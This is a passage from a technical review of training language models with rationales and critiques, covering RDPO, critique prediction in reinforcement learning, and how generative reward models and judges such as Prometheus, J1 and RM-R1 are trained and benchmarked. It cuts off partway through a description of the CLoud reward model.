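The developers took 12,000 training pairs and 512 test prompts from each of two datasets, Intel's Orca DPO Pairs and a version of UltraFeedback. Their main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which also wrote the rationales. They first trained it for one pass on the preferred responses, then trained copies of the resulting model with DPO or RDPO on between 1,000 and 12,000 pairs. GPT-4o judged each comparison three times, with the order of the answers shuffled.

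On Orca, DPO leveled off at about 60% wins over the starting model once it had 9,000 pairs. RDPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. On UltraFeedback, DPO got worse as the data grew, and the developers suspect it was overfitting and exploiting length. In direct comparisons, RDPO trained on 1,000 pairs won more often than it lost against DPO policies trained on 11,000 or 12,000. With more data, it won over 60% of the time on both datasets.

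The comparison used equal numbers of pairs, but RDPO needs more computation per pair. The lengths of the Orca responses, which average 784 characters for the preferred one and 978 for the other, give a rough estimate of how much more. The policy processes both responses once in DPO, and RDPO adds a second pass over both as context for the rationale, plus the rationale itself, which about doubles the computation. By that estimate, 3,000 RDPO pairs take about as much computation as 6,000 DPO pairs, still fewer than 9,000, though someone also has to generate the rationales. Training on all 12,000 pairs took only two to three GPU hours. Where people supply the labels, their time costs far more than that, so needing a third as many pairs would be well worth the extra computation.

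The judge is a bigger problem, because the prompt asked GPT-4o which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", and RDPO's answers on Orca were less than a fifth as long as DPO's. The developers printed three examples of the short, high-level rationales they used, and in all three the stated flaw of the rejected response is that it includes too much. A policy could learn to write shorter answers from a few hundred such rationales. If that is most of what happened, the rationales did reduce the data needed, but only for learning one simple habit that the judge was prompted to reward. They might not reduce the data needed for a hard skill, such as getting the physics right.

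One of their tests, TriviaQA, used factual questions with known answers instead of a judge. The RDPO policies got 35.7% and 33.1% right, against 34.9% and 31.5% for DPO. These gains of 0.8 and 1.6 points are too small for better knowledge to be the main reason for the win rates. RDPO also beat DPO again on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark of instruction following with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, with both Mistral and Llama 3.

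The developers later revised their paper and narrowed its claims. In the new abstract, they name faster convergence as an advantage and say that rationales "can" lead to a better final model. They don't mention hallucination there, although their experiments include the TriviaQA test, which they present as evidence about it.

### Which rationales helped

The developers compared two styles of rationale on Orca. General rationales explain the choice at a high level, and detailed ones point to specifics in the prompt and responses. With 3,000 pairs, policies trained on either style won more than 57% of comparisons against a DPO policy trained on 11,000 pairs. Policies trained on general rationales improved faster, the opposite of what we would expect if rationales worked by identifying what was wrong with a response. The developers' explanation is that general rationales repeat a few themes,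 such as clarity, conciseness and directness, which the model can learn quickly and apply elsewhere. That is plausible, but it also supports the suspicion that the policy is learning a style.

Results varied more between models than between values of $\gamma$:

| Policy | Wins over DPO, general rationales | Wins over DPO, detailed rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60–63% | 60–66% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 55–62% | 56–60% |
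| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 55–58% | 48–51% |

Each range covers the six values of $\gamma$. With 512 test prompts, sampling error alone is about two points, so Zephyr gained nothing from detailed rationales. Results may also vary between runs by more than sampling error. In an experiment on repeated passes over the data, RDPO with general rationales beat DPO 76% of the time after one pass, far above anything in the table, and two further passes didn't help. If the settings were the same, the method's advantage depends heavily on something the developers didn't control, perhaps which DPO checkpoint it was compared with.

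The rationales are not very reliable. In one printed example, the question is which organs secrete hormones that help keep the body's conditions stable. According to the general rationale, the preferred response is better because it simply names the kidneys, while the other "goes into excessive detail". According to the detailed rationale, the same response is better because it explains the hormones in detail, while the other fails to say which hormones they are. These can't both be right, yet Mistral wrote both, each reads well by itself, and each was used in a training set that produced a better policy than DPO did. So the method evidently works despite some false reasons, or else it benefits from something in the text other than the truth of the reasons.

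Rationales also transferred between models. The developers had Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Phi-3-Mini each explain the Orca labels, then trained Mistral and Llama on each set of rationales separately. Every combination beat DPO, and a model did slightly better on its own rationales than on another's. The gains from a model's own rationales are the best evidence that RDPO doesn't just copy knowledge from a stronger model, since a policy can't get facts it lacks from its own explanations. It could still learn to use facts it already has, and the labels might help by indicating which answer to defend.

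The added term also works with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) in place of DPO. ORPO trains a policy to imitate the preferred response while raising its odds relative to the rejected one, and needs no reference model. With rationales added, at $\gamma = 10$, the ORPO policy won 55% of comparisons with plain ORPO and lost 43%. On AlpacaEval, plain ORPO lowered Mistral's score, but adding rationales raised it above its level before training. The rationales may help partly by keeping the policy's writing sensible when the preference loss would otherwise degrade it.

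### What the shuffled rationales do and don't show

To test whether the content of the rationales matters, the developers shuffled the detailed rationales among the pairs so that they no longer matched. A policy trained on the shuffled rationales won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the correct rationales, and lost 99%. The developers also reversed the meaning of the general rationales, so that each argued for the wrong response. The policy trained on those won 10% and lost 87%.

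Neither policy trained on damaged rationales was compared with plain DPO, so these numbers are weaker evidence for good rationales than they appear. A policy trained on shuffled rationales might lose only because it misses the benefit of correct ones, or because the irrelevant text harmed it.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the gap between the two policies comes from harm done by the shuffled rationales. The policy trained with correct rationales beats plain DPO in about 60% of comparisons. If shuffled rationales were merely useless, the policy trained on them would perform like plain DPO and win about 40% of comparisons against the policy trained with correct ones. It won less than 1%. Win rates don't always carry over from one opponent to another, but this difference is too large for that to explain, so training on shuffled rationales must have made the policy much worse than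 plain DPO.

The damage from shuffled rationales is unsurprising given the loss. If each rationale token counts as much as a response token, or 40 times as much, shuffling trains the policy to write text unrelated to what it has just read. A model that learns to ignore its context will answer badly whatever the preference term does. Reversed rationales, which stay on topic and are wrong only about which response is better, did less damage.

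So the content of the rationales affects the policy, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain over DPO comes from the reasons in them. Testing that would require relevant text that gives no reasons, such as a neutral summary of both responses that doesn't indicate which is better. The gain would come from extra practice on relevant text if a policy trained to write these summaries also beat DPO with a third of the pairs, and from the reasons if it only matched DPO.

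### Predicting critiques in reinforcement learning

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later applied nearly the same idea to reinforcement learning, with a better-controlled experiment. In this method, a policy attempts a problem, a much larger model critiques the attempt, and the policy tries again. Besides learning from the usual reward, the policy learns to predict the critique of its own attempt. As with RDPO, the policy gets no feedback text at test time and has to answer on the first try.

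They compared this with two forms of GRPO. In one, the policy makes a single attempt and gets no critique. In the other, it is given the critique and revises its attempt, but doesn't learn to predict the critique. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct after training.

| Test | GRPO, single attempt | GRPO, critique read but not predicted | Critique predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
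| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 52.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 55.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 |

The middle column is the useful comparison because that policy also had critiques. On two of the puzzles, reading critiques did not improve first-attempt accuracy, but adding the prediction loss more than doubled it. On Binary Matrix, reading critiques worked nearly as well without the prediction loss. The gains in mathematics are modest. On AIME24, a competition with 30 problems, the largest gain over single-attempt GRPO was from 5.8% to 8.3%, or less than one problem.

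Song and colleagues attribute the gains to the fact that rewards provide little information when a model usually fails. The untrained policy solved Binary Matrix about once in 1,000 attempts, so almost every group of attempts would contain only failures, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. A critique of a failed attempt still provides dozens of tokens to learn from. They prove a version of this for a simplified policy trained on a fixed set of attempts, and show that critiques can inform parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. In their theorem, unlike the one for RDPO, the model predicts the feedback, as it does in practice.

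The argument applies less well to preference pairs. Every pair has a winner, so DPO can learn something from each one, and there is no long run of failures for rationales to shorten. Rationales should therefore help less there, and win rates of about 60% are far less dramatic than the jump on the logic puzzles.

The critiques also came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the policy had 8 billion. When a critique identifies the wrong step in a puzzle, a policy that learns to predict it is partly learning from a more capable model. Song and colleagues tested whether the content of critiques matters by replacing them with one sentence saying whether the answer was correct, and found that full critiques worked better. But they ran this test on ordinary GRPO and on their other method, which trains the policy to give its revised answer immediately, and not on critique prediction. A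 policy that learned to predict only "correct" or "incorrect" would also practice spotting its own errors, and might capture a good part of the gain.

RDPO worked without a stronger teacher, but its experiments did not separate the effect of reasons from that of other relevant text. Critique prediction clearly adds a benefit beyond reading the same critiques, but a much stronger model wrote them.

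### Other uses for the same text

Predicting a rationale is only one way to use it in training. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains the policy to write a response given the feedback, rather than the feedback given a response. The policy learns first from a fixed collection of responses with feedback and then from its own new ones, and no one has to turn the feedback into a number. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that a model trained on feedback as context may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong. RDPO's policy never has to follow a rationale, but it has a different weakness because it learns to write rationales for whichever response someone has marked as better.

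Critiques can also improve the preference pairs themselves. In *LongDPO* (2025), a method for long texts, a reward model writes critiques of preferred responses that scored poorly, and a generator uses them to write better versions. Ordinary DPO then trains on the improved pairs, with no rationale in the loss. This may be a better use of the text than RDPO's, which leaves the preferred responses unchanged. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the preferred responses largely determines how well DPO works, and that the quality of the rejected ones matters much less.

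In their September 2026 survey, Tayal and colleagues still consider it unclear when verbal feedback lets a model learn from fewer examples. A direct test for preference pairs would train three policies using the same 3,000 pairs and the same limit on generated text. One policy would learn from rationales, another from preferred responses that a model had rewritten using critiques, and a third from neutral summaries. The judge's instructions shouldn't mention conciseness.

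## How are evaluator models trained to write feedback before a verdict?

RDPO trains the policy to write reasons that no user reads, but a generative reward model writes its reasons before its verdict, so they can influence the verdict. The easiest way to get such a model is to prompt a strong general-purpose one, which is also the most common way according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). This can be expensive. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated that grading a family of models on 1,000 test items with GPT-4 could cost over $2,000. They also complained that OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time, which makes results hard to reproduce.

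Researchers have therefore trained smaller models as judges. In 2023 they trained these models to copy GPT-4's feedback. In 2024 they had models learn from their own successful judgments, and in 2025 they turned to reinforcement learning that rewards a correct verdict. In all of these methods, language models wrote the reasons for preferring one response to another, and people contributed prompts, labels and a few scoring criteria.

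*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a preference pair simple enough to illustrate every training recipe. The task is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is a sentence listing sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. Response A is labeled as preferred. It gives two animals, as requested, while B gives three.

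### Copying GPT-4's feedback (2023–2024)

Kim and colleagues built the training data for their evaluator, Prometheus, from scoring rubrics. They wrote 50 by hand, each describing one quality, such as whether a response is formal enough to send to one's boss, and explaining what would earn each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 used these as examples to produce 1,000 rubrics, then wrote 20 instructions for each. For every instruction, it wrote a reference answer worth a 5 and five other responses, one designed to earn each score, each with feedback explaining its score. This gave 100,000 responses with feedback, 20,000 at each score, so that a model couldn't do well by favoring one number.

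GPT-4 was given the score before it wrote the feedback, so the feedback shows how to justify a score rather than how to work one out.

Prometheus is a version of Llama-2-Chat with 7 or 13 billion parameters. It receives the instruction, a response, the rubric and the reference answer, and learns to write the feedback and then the score. For the ocean prompt, the rubric might be whether the response gives exactly what the user requested, and the reference answer might be "Clownfish and blue whale." GPT-4 might write that response B lists three animals instead of two, and then give it a 3. Training raises the probability of every token in that feedback and score, so it is a form of rationale supervision that uses machine-written rationales. If the feedback is 100 tokens long, the score makes up about 1% of the tokens, so the model can lower its loss considerably by learning to imitate GPT-4's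 wording, even if its scores are poor.

When Kim and colleagues trained the 7B model without the reference answer, the correlation between its scores and GPT-4's on new examples fell from 0.86 to 0.64. They attribute the drop to the model having to solve the task itself when it has no reference to compare with the response. But using references requires someone to supply a good answer for every prompt.

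To compare Prometheus's scores with human ones, the researchers had crowdworkers score responses to 45 prompts, each with its own rubric. Prometheus's scores correlated with the crowdworkers' at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. The crowdworkers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. They rejected Prometheus's feedback mainly for being too critical, and GPT-4's mainly for being too general.

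The correlation of 0.897 now looks optimistic. It came from only 45 prompts, and the researchers had left out code and mathematics. Some of the prompts also came from a test set built in the same way as the training data, with responses written to deserve scores from 1 to 5. Such obvious differences in quality make a high correlation easier to reach. On FLASK, a larger set of 2,000 human judgments, the correlation was only 0.449 for Prometheus and 0.679 for a later version of GPT-4.

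Another early model, Auto-J, also learned from GPT-4, according to *Self-Judge* (2024). According to *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), its developers trained it on real user queries from 58 scenarios, and it can judge a single response or compare two. It writes a critique in both cases.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, wanted an evaluator that could do both jobs better. They already had five scored responses to each of 20,000 instructions. Five responses can form ten pairs, which gave them 200,000 pairs, and the existing scores determined the winners. GPT-4 then wrote new feedback for each pair, covering what the responses had in common and how they differed. The obvious next step would be to train one model on both datasets. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model separately, one to score and one to compare, and then averaged their weights (the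 numbers that training adjusts):

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{compare}}$$

If a weight is 0.2 in the scoring model and 0.6 in the comparing model, $\alpha = 0.5$ makes it 0.4 in the merged model. The final version uses a variant of this formula that first discards a random part of what each model learned and scales up the rest.

With Mixtral-8x7B as the base model, the merged evaluator agreed with people on 79.2% of pairs, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 75.3% for a model trained on both datasets together. With the smaller Mistral-7B, merging was only 0.4 points better. Merging two models that had learned the same task didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come from averaging alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that scoring and comparing are similar enough to combine but different enough to complement each other, though they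 admit that they can't really explain the result.

The table shows percent agreement with human choices, without ties, and correlation with human scores on FLASK. HHH Alignment is Anthropic's set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Evaluator | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J's test set | FLASK correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, prompted | 77.4 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 0.420 |
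| Auto-J, 13B | 75.6 | 69.1 | 76.6 | 0.473 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 85.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4 (late 2023) | 91.0 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 0.679 |

Prometheus 2 scored well above Auto-J but below GPT-4. Its training raised agreement with people by six to eight points on two of the tests but by only half a point on MT-Bench (first row).

### Learning from their own judgments (2024)

Training an evaluator on a stronger model's reasoning can make it less accurate. Mahan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GPT-4's reasoning about pairs from UltraFeedback, and it then agreed with the labels on 62.6% of new pairs, compared with 67.8% when it was prompted without training. They suspect that a model trained on text unlike its own produces reasoning on unfamiliar tasks that differs from what it learned. When they used GPT-4's reasoning only in the first round and the model's own in two later rounds,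 agreement rose to 71.7%.

Later rounds of training use a method from the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which researchers developed in 2022 for questions with known answers. A model reasons through each question several times, developers keep the attempts that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on those. For a reward model, the known answer is the preference label, so the method requires labeled comparisons but no human-written rationales.

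Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2024) also avoided human labels in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They took 20,582 prompts from real users and had a language model answer each one. The model then wrote a related but different prompt and answered that. For the ocean prompt, the second version might ask for two animals that live in rivers, and the answer might be "Otter and trout." Because that answer is wrong for the original prompt, the researchers could label the first answer as better without asking anyone.

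They then repeated two steps:

1. The current model judges each pair 15 times, writing its reasons before each verdict. The researchers keep one judgment at random from those with the correct verdict, and drop the pair if there are none.
2. They train the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct to imitate the judgments they kept, and use the result as the judge in the next round.

For the very first round, a different model, Mixtral, wrote the judgments.

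The filter is fairly loose. A judge that picks the right response in a given pair only 10% of the time still has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 15 attempts, and the reasons given for that lucky verdict go into the training set.

After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. Similar training with labels from the human ratings in HelpSteer2 gave 85.6%. Agreement with human choices on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. A likely reason is that the synthetic pairs mostly teach a judge to notice when a response answers the wrong question, while people comparing two chatbots usually see two responses to the right question.

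Mahan and colleagues got no such improvement from imitation. Their 8B model scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback after training on its own correct judgments, about the same as before. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* for Con-J, a 7B judge. Imitating its own correct judgments raised its accuracy from 53.6% to 54.6% on creative writing and from 63.4% to 64.2% on mathematics. They argue that correct and incorrect judgments look too much alike. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for some pairs, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for others. A model that imitates both may learn the wording without learning when each version applies.

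Both teams solved this with DPO, using judgments in place of responses. The preferred text is a judgment, including its reasons, that reaches the correct verdict, and the rejected text is one that doesn't. For the ocean pair, Mahan and colleagues print one judgment from an untrained model and one from a model trained in this way. The untrained model picks B for giving "a more comprehensive list". The trained model writes that A "lacks depth and detail" but picks A because B lists three animals when the user wanted two. A training example would consist of two texts like these. DPO makes the entire correct judgment, including its criticism of A's depth, more likely relative to the entire incorrect one, even though that criticism has nothing to do with why A is better.

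The improvement was substantial, with Mahan and colleagues' model reaching 73.9% on UltraFeedback and Con-J reaching 72.4% on creative writing and 85.0% on mathematics. Ye and colleagues also kept an imitation term in the loss, with a weight of one millionth. For a judgment of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, this term adds about 0.0001 to a loss that starts at 0.69, so the training is almost entirely DPO.

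Sampling eight judgments doesn't always produce both a correct and an incorrect one, since a judge may pick the same response every time. Ye and colleagues therefore also gave Con-J hints, asking for one judgment after telling it that A was better and another after telling it that B was better. This guarantees a pair of opposing judgments for every prompt, and without it the accuracy on creative writing was only 61.3%. Mahan and colleagues similarly gave a model the correct label and trained on the justification it wrote. The resulting judge did well on UltraFeedback but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. These findings are compatible, because Ye and colleagues tested the effect of hints only on the kinds of pairs Con-J was trained on. Justifying a known label may teach a judge the preferences in one dataset without teaching it to judge in general.

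Con-J was trained on about 220,000 human labels across creative writing, mathematics and code. One annotator labeled each pair and another checked it, but neither explained the choice. On creative writing, GPT-4o agreed with these labels only 55.6% of the time. Con-J, which has 7 billion parameters, beat it by 17 points because the labels contained information about these annotators' tastes that GPT-4o didn't have.

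### Rewarding only the verdict (2025)

DPO learns from judgments that the model wrote before training started. As the model improves, it stops making some of the mistakes in those judgments and starts making new ones. Reinforcement learning samples new judgments throughout training, so it can correct the mistakes the model currently makes. In the first half of 2025, four teams trained evaluators this way with GRPO, and all based the reward on whether the verdict matched the label.

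On the ocean pair, suppose the model writes four judgments. The first picks A because B lists too many animals. The second lists two ocean animals itself, compares, and also picks A. The third picks A because it is shorter, and the fourth picks B because it is more informative. If a correct verdict (here, A) earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the rewards have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. GRPO therefore gives +0.58 to each judgment that picked A and −1.73 to the one that picked B. The judgment based on length gets the same value as the one based on the user's request. One of the four teams gave 0 instead of −1 for a wrong verdict, but the results here would be the same because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

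**DeepSeek's generalist reward model.** *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles for each prompt, then critiques each response and scores it from 1 to 10. The team's first experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, its accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench hardly changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores, it rose to 77.8%. Some of that gain comes from using the right answers to choose the principles.

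Training had two stages. In the first, existing models judged each example several times, and the researchers discarded the wrong judgments, along with examples so easy that every judgment was right. They added some judgments written with the correct answer as a hint, but these sometimes skipped the reasoning, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage used GRPO, with a reward of +1 if the model gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise.

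DeepSeek-GRM's main addition is repeated sampling. The judge writes several sets of principles and critiques for the same pair, and the scores for each response are then added up. If three samples give A and B scores of 7 and 7, 8 and 6, and 6 and 7, A wins by 21 to 20, although each response won one sample and they tied on the other. Summing also gives a finer scale, since three samples can produce totals from 3 to 30. The researchers trained another reward model, which outputs only a number, to recognize poor critiques and guide how the scores are combined. With 32 samples and this extra model, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 65.2% on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines human votes from Chatbot Arena with questions that have checkable answers.

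*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that first decides what kind of task it has. If the task is mathematics, code or another reasoning problem, the judge solves it and compares the responses with its own solution. Otherwise it writes a rubric, weights each criterion, explains the weights, and applies the rubric. For the ocean pair, it might give 60% to following the instruction and 40% to accuracy. The judge's own solution and rubric replace the reference answer and rubric that Prometheus had to be given.

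The researchers first trained RM-R1 to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave these stronger models the label and asked them to justify it. They then trained RM-R1 with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 or −1 that depended only on whether its verdict matched the label.

| Qwen-2.5-32B after | RewardBench accuracy |
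|---|---|
| Prompting only | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5 |
| The same, with self-written rubrics | 90.1 |
| The same, with tasks sorted by type | 90.8 |
| The same, after imitating stronger models | 91.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained and imitation for only 0.6. The training curves of a 14B model are better evidence for imitation. The model's reward rose smoothly with imitation but dropped sharply near the end of training without it.

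The main example in the RM-R1 paper shows how rubrics can help and how they can go wrong. Two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease in response to a user's question. A model trained without imitation picked the first list because it was comprehensive and well organized. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight, 40%, and picked the second list, which was the labeled winner. It did so partly because the first list included vision loss, which it considered untypical but which is a known complication of the disease.

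*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained without examples of how to judge. The developers started with models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, then trained them on about 420,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. GPT-4o labeled 80,000 of these pairs, and 180,000 came from questions with checkable answers. The prompt lists general criteria, such as accuracy and level of detail, but doesn't specify how to reason about them.

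This judge can only compare two responses at a time, so its developers use tournaments for larger groups. In a knockout tournament, the winner of each comparison goes on to the next round, and finding the best of 32 responses takes 31 comparisons. To score every response, they compare each one with all the others and convert the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. This takes 496 comparisons for 32 responses, although sampling only some of them reduces the computation. Each comparison can also be decided by a majority vote over repeated judgments. With five votes, the 32B judge found a correct answer among 32 candidates in 79.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a single judgment.

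Pairwise judges often favor whichever response comes first. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this through the reward. Its model judges every pair in both orders and gets a reward of 1 only if it picks the right response both times. If each verdict were rewarded separately, a judge that always picked the first response would be right half the time and get 0.5 on average. Under J1's rule, it gets 0. The ocean pair would appear once with "Dolphin and shark" first and once with it second, and the model would have to pick "Dolphin and shark" both times to get the reward.

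Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of their judge that reads one response at a time and scores it. They had pairs labeled with the better response, but no correct scores to train on, so they had the judge score the two responses separately and gave it a reward of 1 if the better response got the higher score. The order of the responses can't affect this judge because it never sees them together.

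J1's training data was all synthetic. It consisted of 17,000 pairs made with the Self-Taught Evaluator's method and 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. An earlier model, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs with DPO, which allows a fairly direct comparison with J1's reinforcement learning. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 69.6% on PPE and EvalPlanner scored 67.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore had a small advantage on PPE, but EvalPlanner scored half a point higher on RewardBench.

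J1 also beat DeepSeek-GRM, which had trained on more than a million examples. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the base model, since the Llama model J1 started from scored 65.8% on PPE before J1's training, already above DeepSeek-GRM's 62.2%. Whitehouse and colleagues credit their training method and data.

Reinforcement learning raised J1's accuracy on the PPE questions with checkable answers to 72.9%, from 65.7% for the untrained Llama model. On the human votes from Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The Self-Taught Evaluator had shown the same pattern, with a large gain on RewardBench and a small one on human choices. Both models learned from synthetic pairs, whose labels contain no information about what people like. Writing out reasons can help a judge apply a standard, but the judge has to learn that standard from the labels. Con-J, which trained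 on human labels, gained 19 points on creative writing.

### The state of open evaluators

The table shows how the main evaluators since late 2024 were trained and how they scored. All of them learned partly or entirely from text they had written themselves. The Self-Taught Evaluator in the table is a version based on Llama 3.1, and Con-J is the public version, which didn't use the 220,000 commercial pairs.

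| Evaluator | Other sources of reasons | Source of labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J, 7B | none | public preference pairs | 86.5 | – |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | Mixtral, in the first round | synthetic pairs | 90.2 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | existing models, in the first stage | preference datasets | 86.0 | – |
| RM-R1, 32B | o3 and Claude, in the first stage | public preference pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 |
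| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | none | public pairs, GPT-4o, answer keys | 91.2 | – |
| J1, 70B | none | synthetic pairs, answer keys | 93.3 | 82.7 |

J1 has the highest RewardBench score in this group. The 32B Reward Reasoning Model is less than half J1's size, but on the knowledge, mathematics and science questions in PPE it scored 81.7% with five votes, while J1 scored 78.2% with 32 votes. Another version of RM-R1 started from a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. It skipped the stage of copying o3 and Claude and scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, slightly above J1. Teaching a model how to judge therefore seems less important if it can already reason. Anyone can download RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Models.

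These scores date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show which open evaluator is strongest in late 2026. They are also less precise than they look. Whitehouse and colleagues report a RewardBench score of 90.6% for DeepSeek-R1, while *Reward Reasoning Model* lists 84.9% for a model of the same name. That gap is larger than the one between J1 and RM-R1.

A specialized judge may not be the best choice. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and no special training as a judge, scored 88.6% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench in Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, compared with 82.7% and 60.0% for J1. Developers who can afford to run a large open model may do better by prompting a recent one than by using any of the evaluators in the table.

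More recent work tries to reduce the need for labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) criticizes earlier generative reward models for depending on labeled data and multi-stage training. It instead trains a model on the consistency of its own outputs. This is cheaper, but a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a judge that always picked the longer response to the ocean prompt would be perfectly consistent.

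## Does writing reasons first make a reward model's verdicts more accurate?

A fair test of whether writing reasons first improves accuracy would be to train two reward models from the same base model on the same pairs and have only one of them write reasons. Comparing the open evaluators of 2024 and 2025 doesn't isolate this effect, because they started from different base models and learned from different data. Several teams have come close to a fair test since 2024, with conflicting results. Reasons lowered accuracy on RewardBench by two points in one experiment and raised it by one to six in others.

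A gain in accuracy could have three causes. A model that writes reasons does more computation before its verdict, because it processes every token it writes. It may have had better supervision, since a critique contains more information than a label, especially if a stronger model wrote it. Or it may have started from a better base model than the scalar model it is compared with. If the gain comes from the extra computation, the model can write its own reasons, and there is no need to pay annotators for them.

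### Training on human justifications

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA published the most direct test of human-written reasons in October 2024. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference in several ways. The Pairwise Justifier read a prompt and two responses and learned to write an annotator's justification followed by the verdict. It trained on up to three justifications per pair and on both orders of the responses. Another version learned to write only the verdict. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench. The "one justification" and "one order" rows each differ from the Pairwise Justifier in one way.

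| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct trained on | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted as a judge) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| The same, one justification per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| The same, one order per pair | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Verdict sentence without the reasons | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
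| Bare label | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Preferences, as a plain scalar model | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences and ratings, best scalar model | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Justifications lowered overall accuracy from 90.0% to 88.1%. Three justifications per pair were better than one because accuracy rose by more than ten points on Chat-Hard, which contains trick questions and pairs with subtle differences. Chat-Hard was also the only category where justifications beat the label alone, by 82.2% to 80.0%. That lead amounts to ten of the category's 456 pairs and could easily be chance. The six-point loss on Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, is too large to be easily explained by chance.

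Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns why one response is better more effectively by working it out itself than by following human explanations. They also think reasons from general chat may not carry over to specialized areas such as mathematics. An annotator's four-sentence comment is indeed a poor example of how to check a proof. But the verdict-sentence row complicates their explanation. The model in that row wrote a sentence stating which response was better, with no reasons, and scored only 0.3 points more than the full Pairwise Justifier. Most of the loss appeared with the switch from a label to a sentence, before reasons were added. The sentences came from individual annotators, some of whom may have disagreed with the final label, and this could have lowered the score more than the reasons did.

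The best scalar model's six-point lead is even weaker evidence about the effect of reasons. The plain scalar model, which used only the preference labels, scored 91.5. Three additions raised that score by 2.6 points: weighting each pair by how strongly annotators felt, starting from a model trained on their helpfulness ratings, and pushing the weights slightly further in the direction training had already moved them. Another 1.5 points separate the plain scalar model from the generative model that wrote only the label. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses at once is harder than scoring each by itself. The justifications account for the remaining 1.9 points.

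They also warn that their dataset is small and covers general topics, and that annotators could write however they liked. They say the result could be different with more pairs, another domain or stricter guidelines.

### A critique before the score

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) describe CLoud, a reward model that writes a critique of a single response and then outputs a scalar score based on the prompt, the response and the critique.

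Training has three steps:

1. The base model learns to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.
2. It writes its own critique of every response in the training set, and these replace the larger model's.
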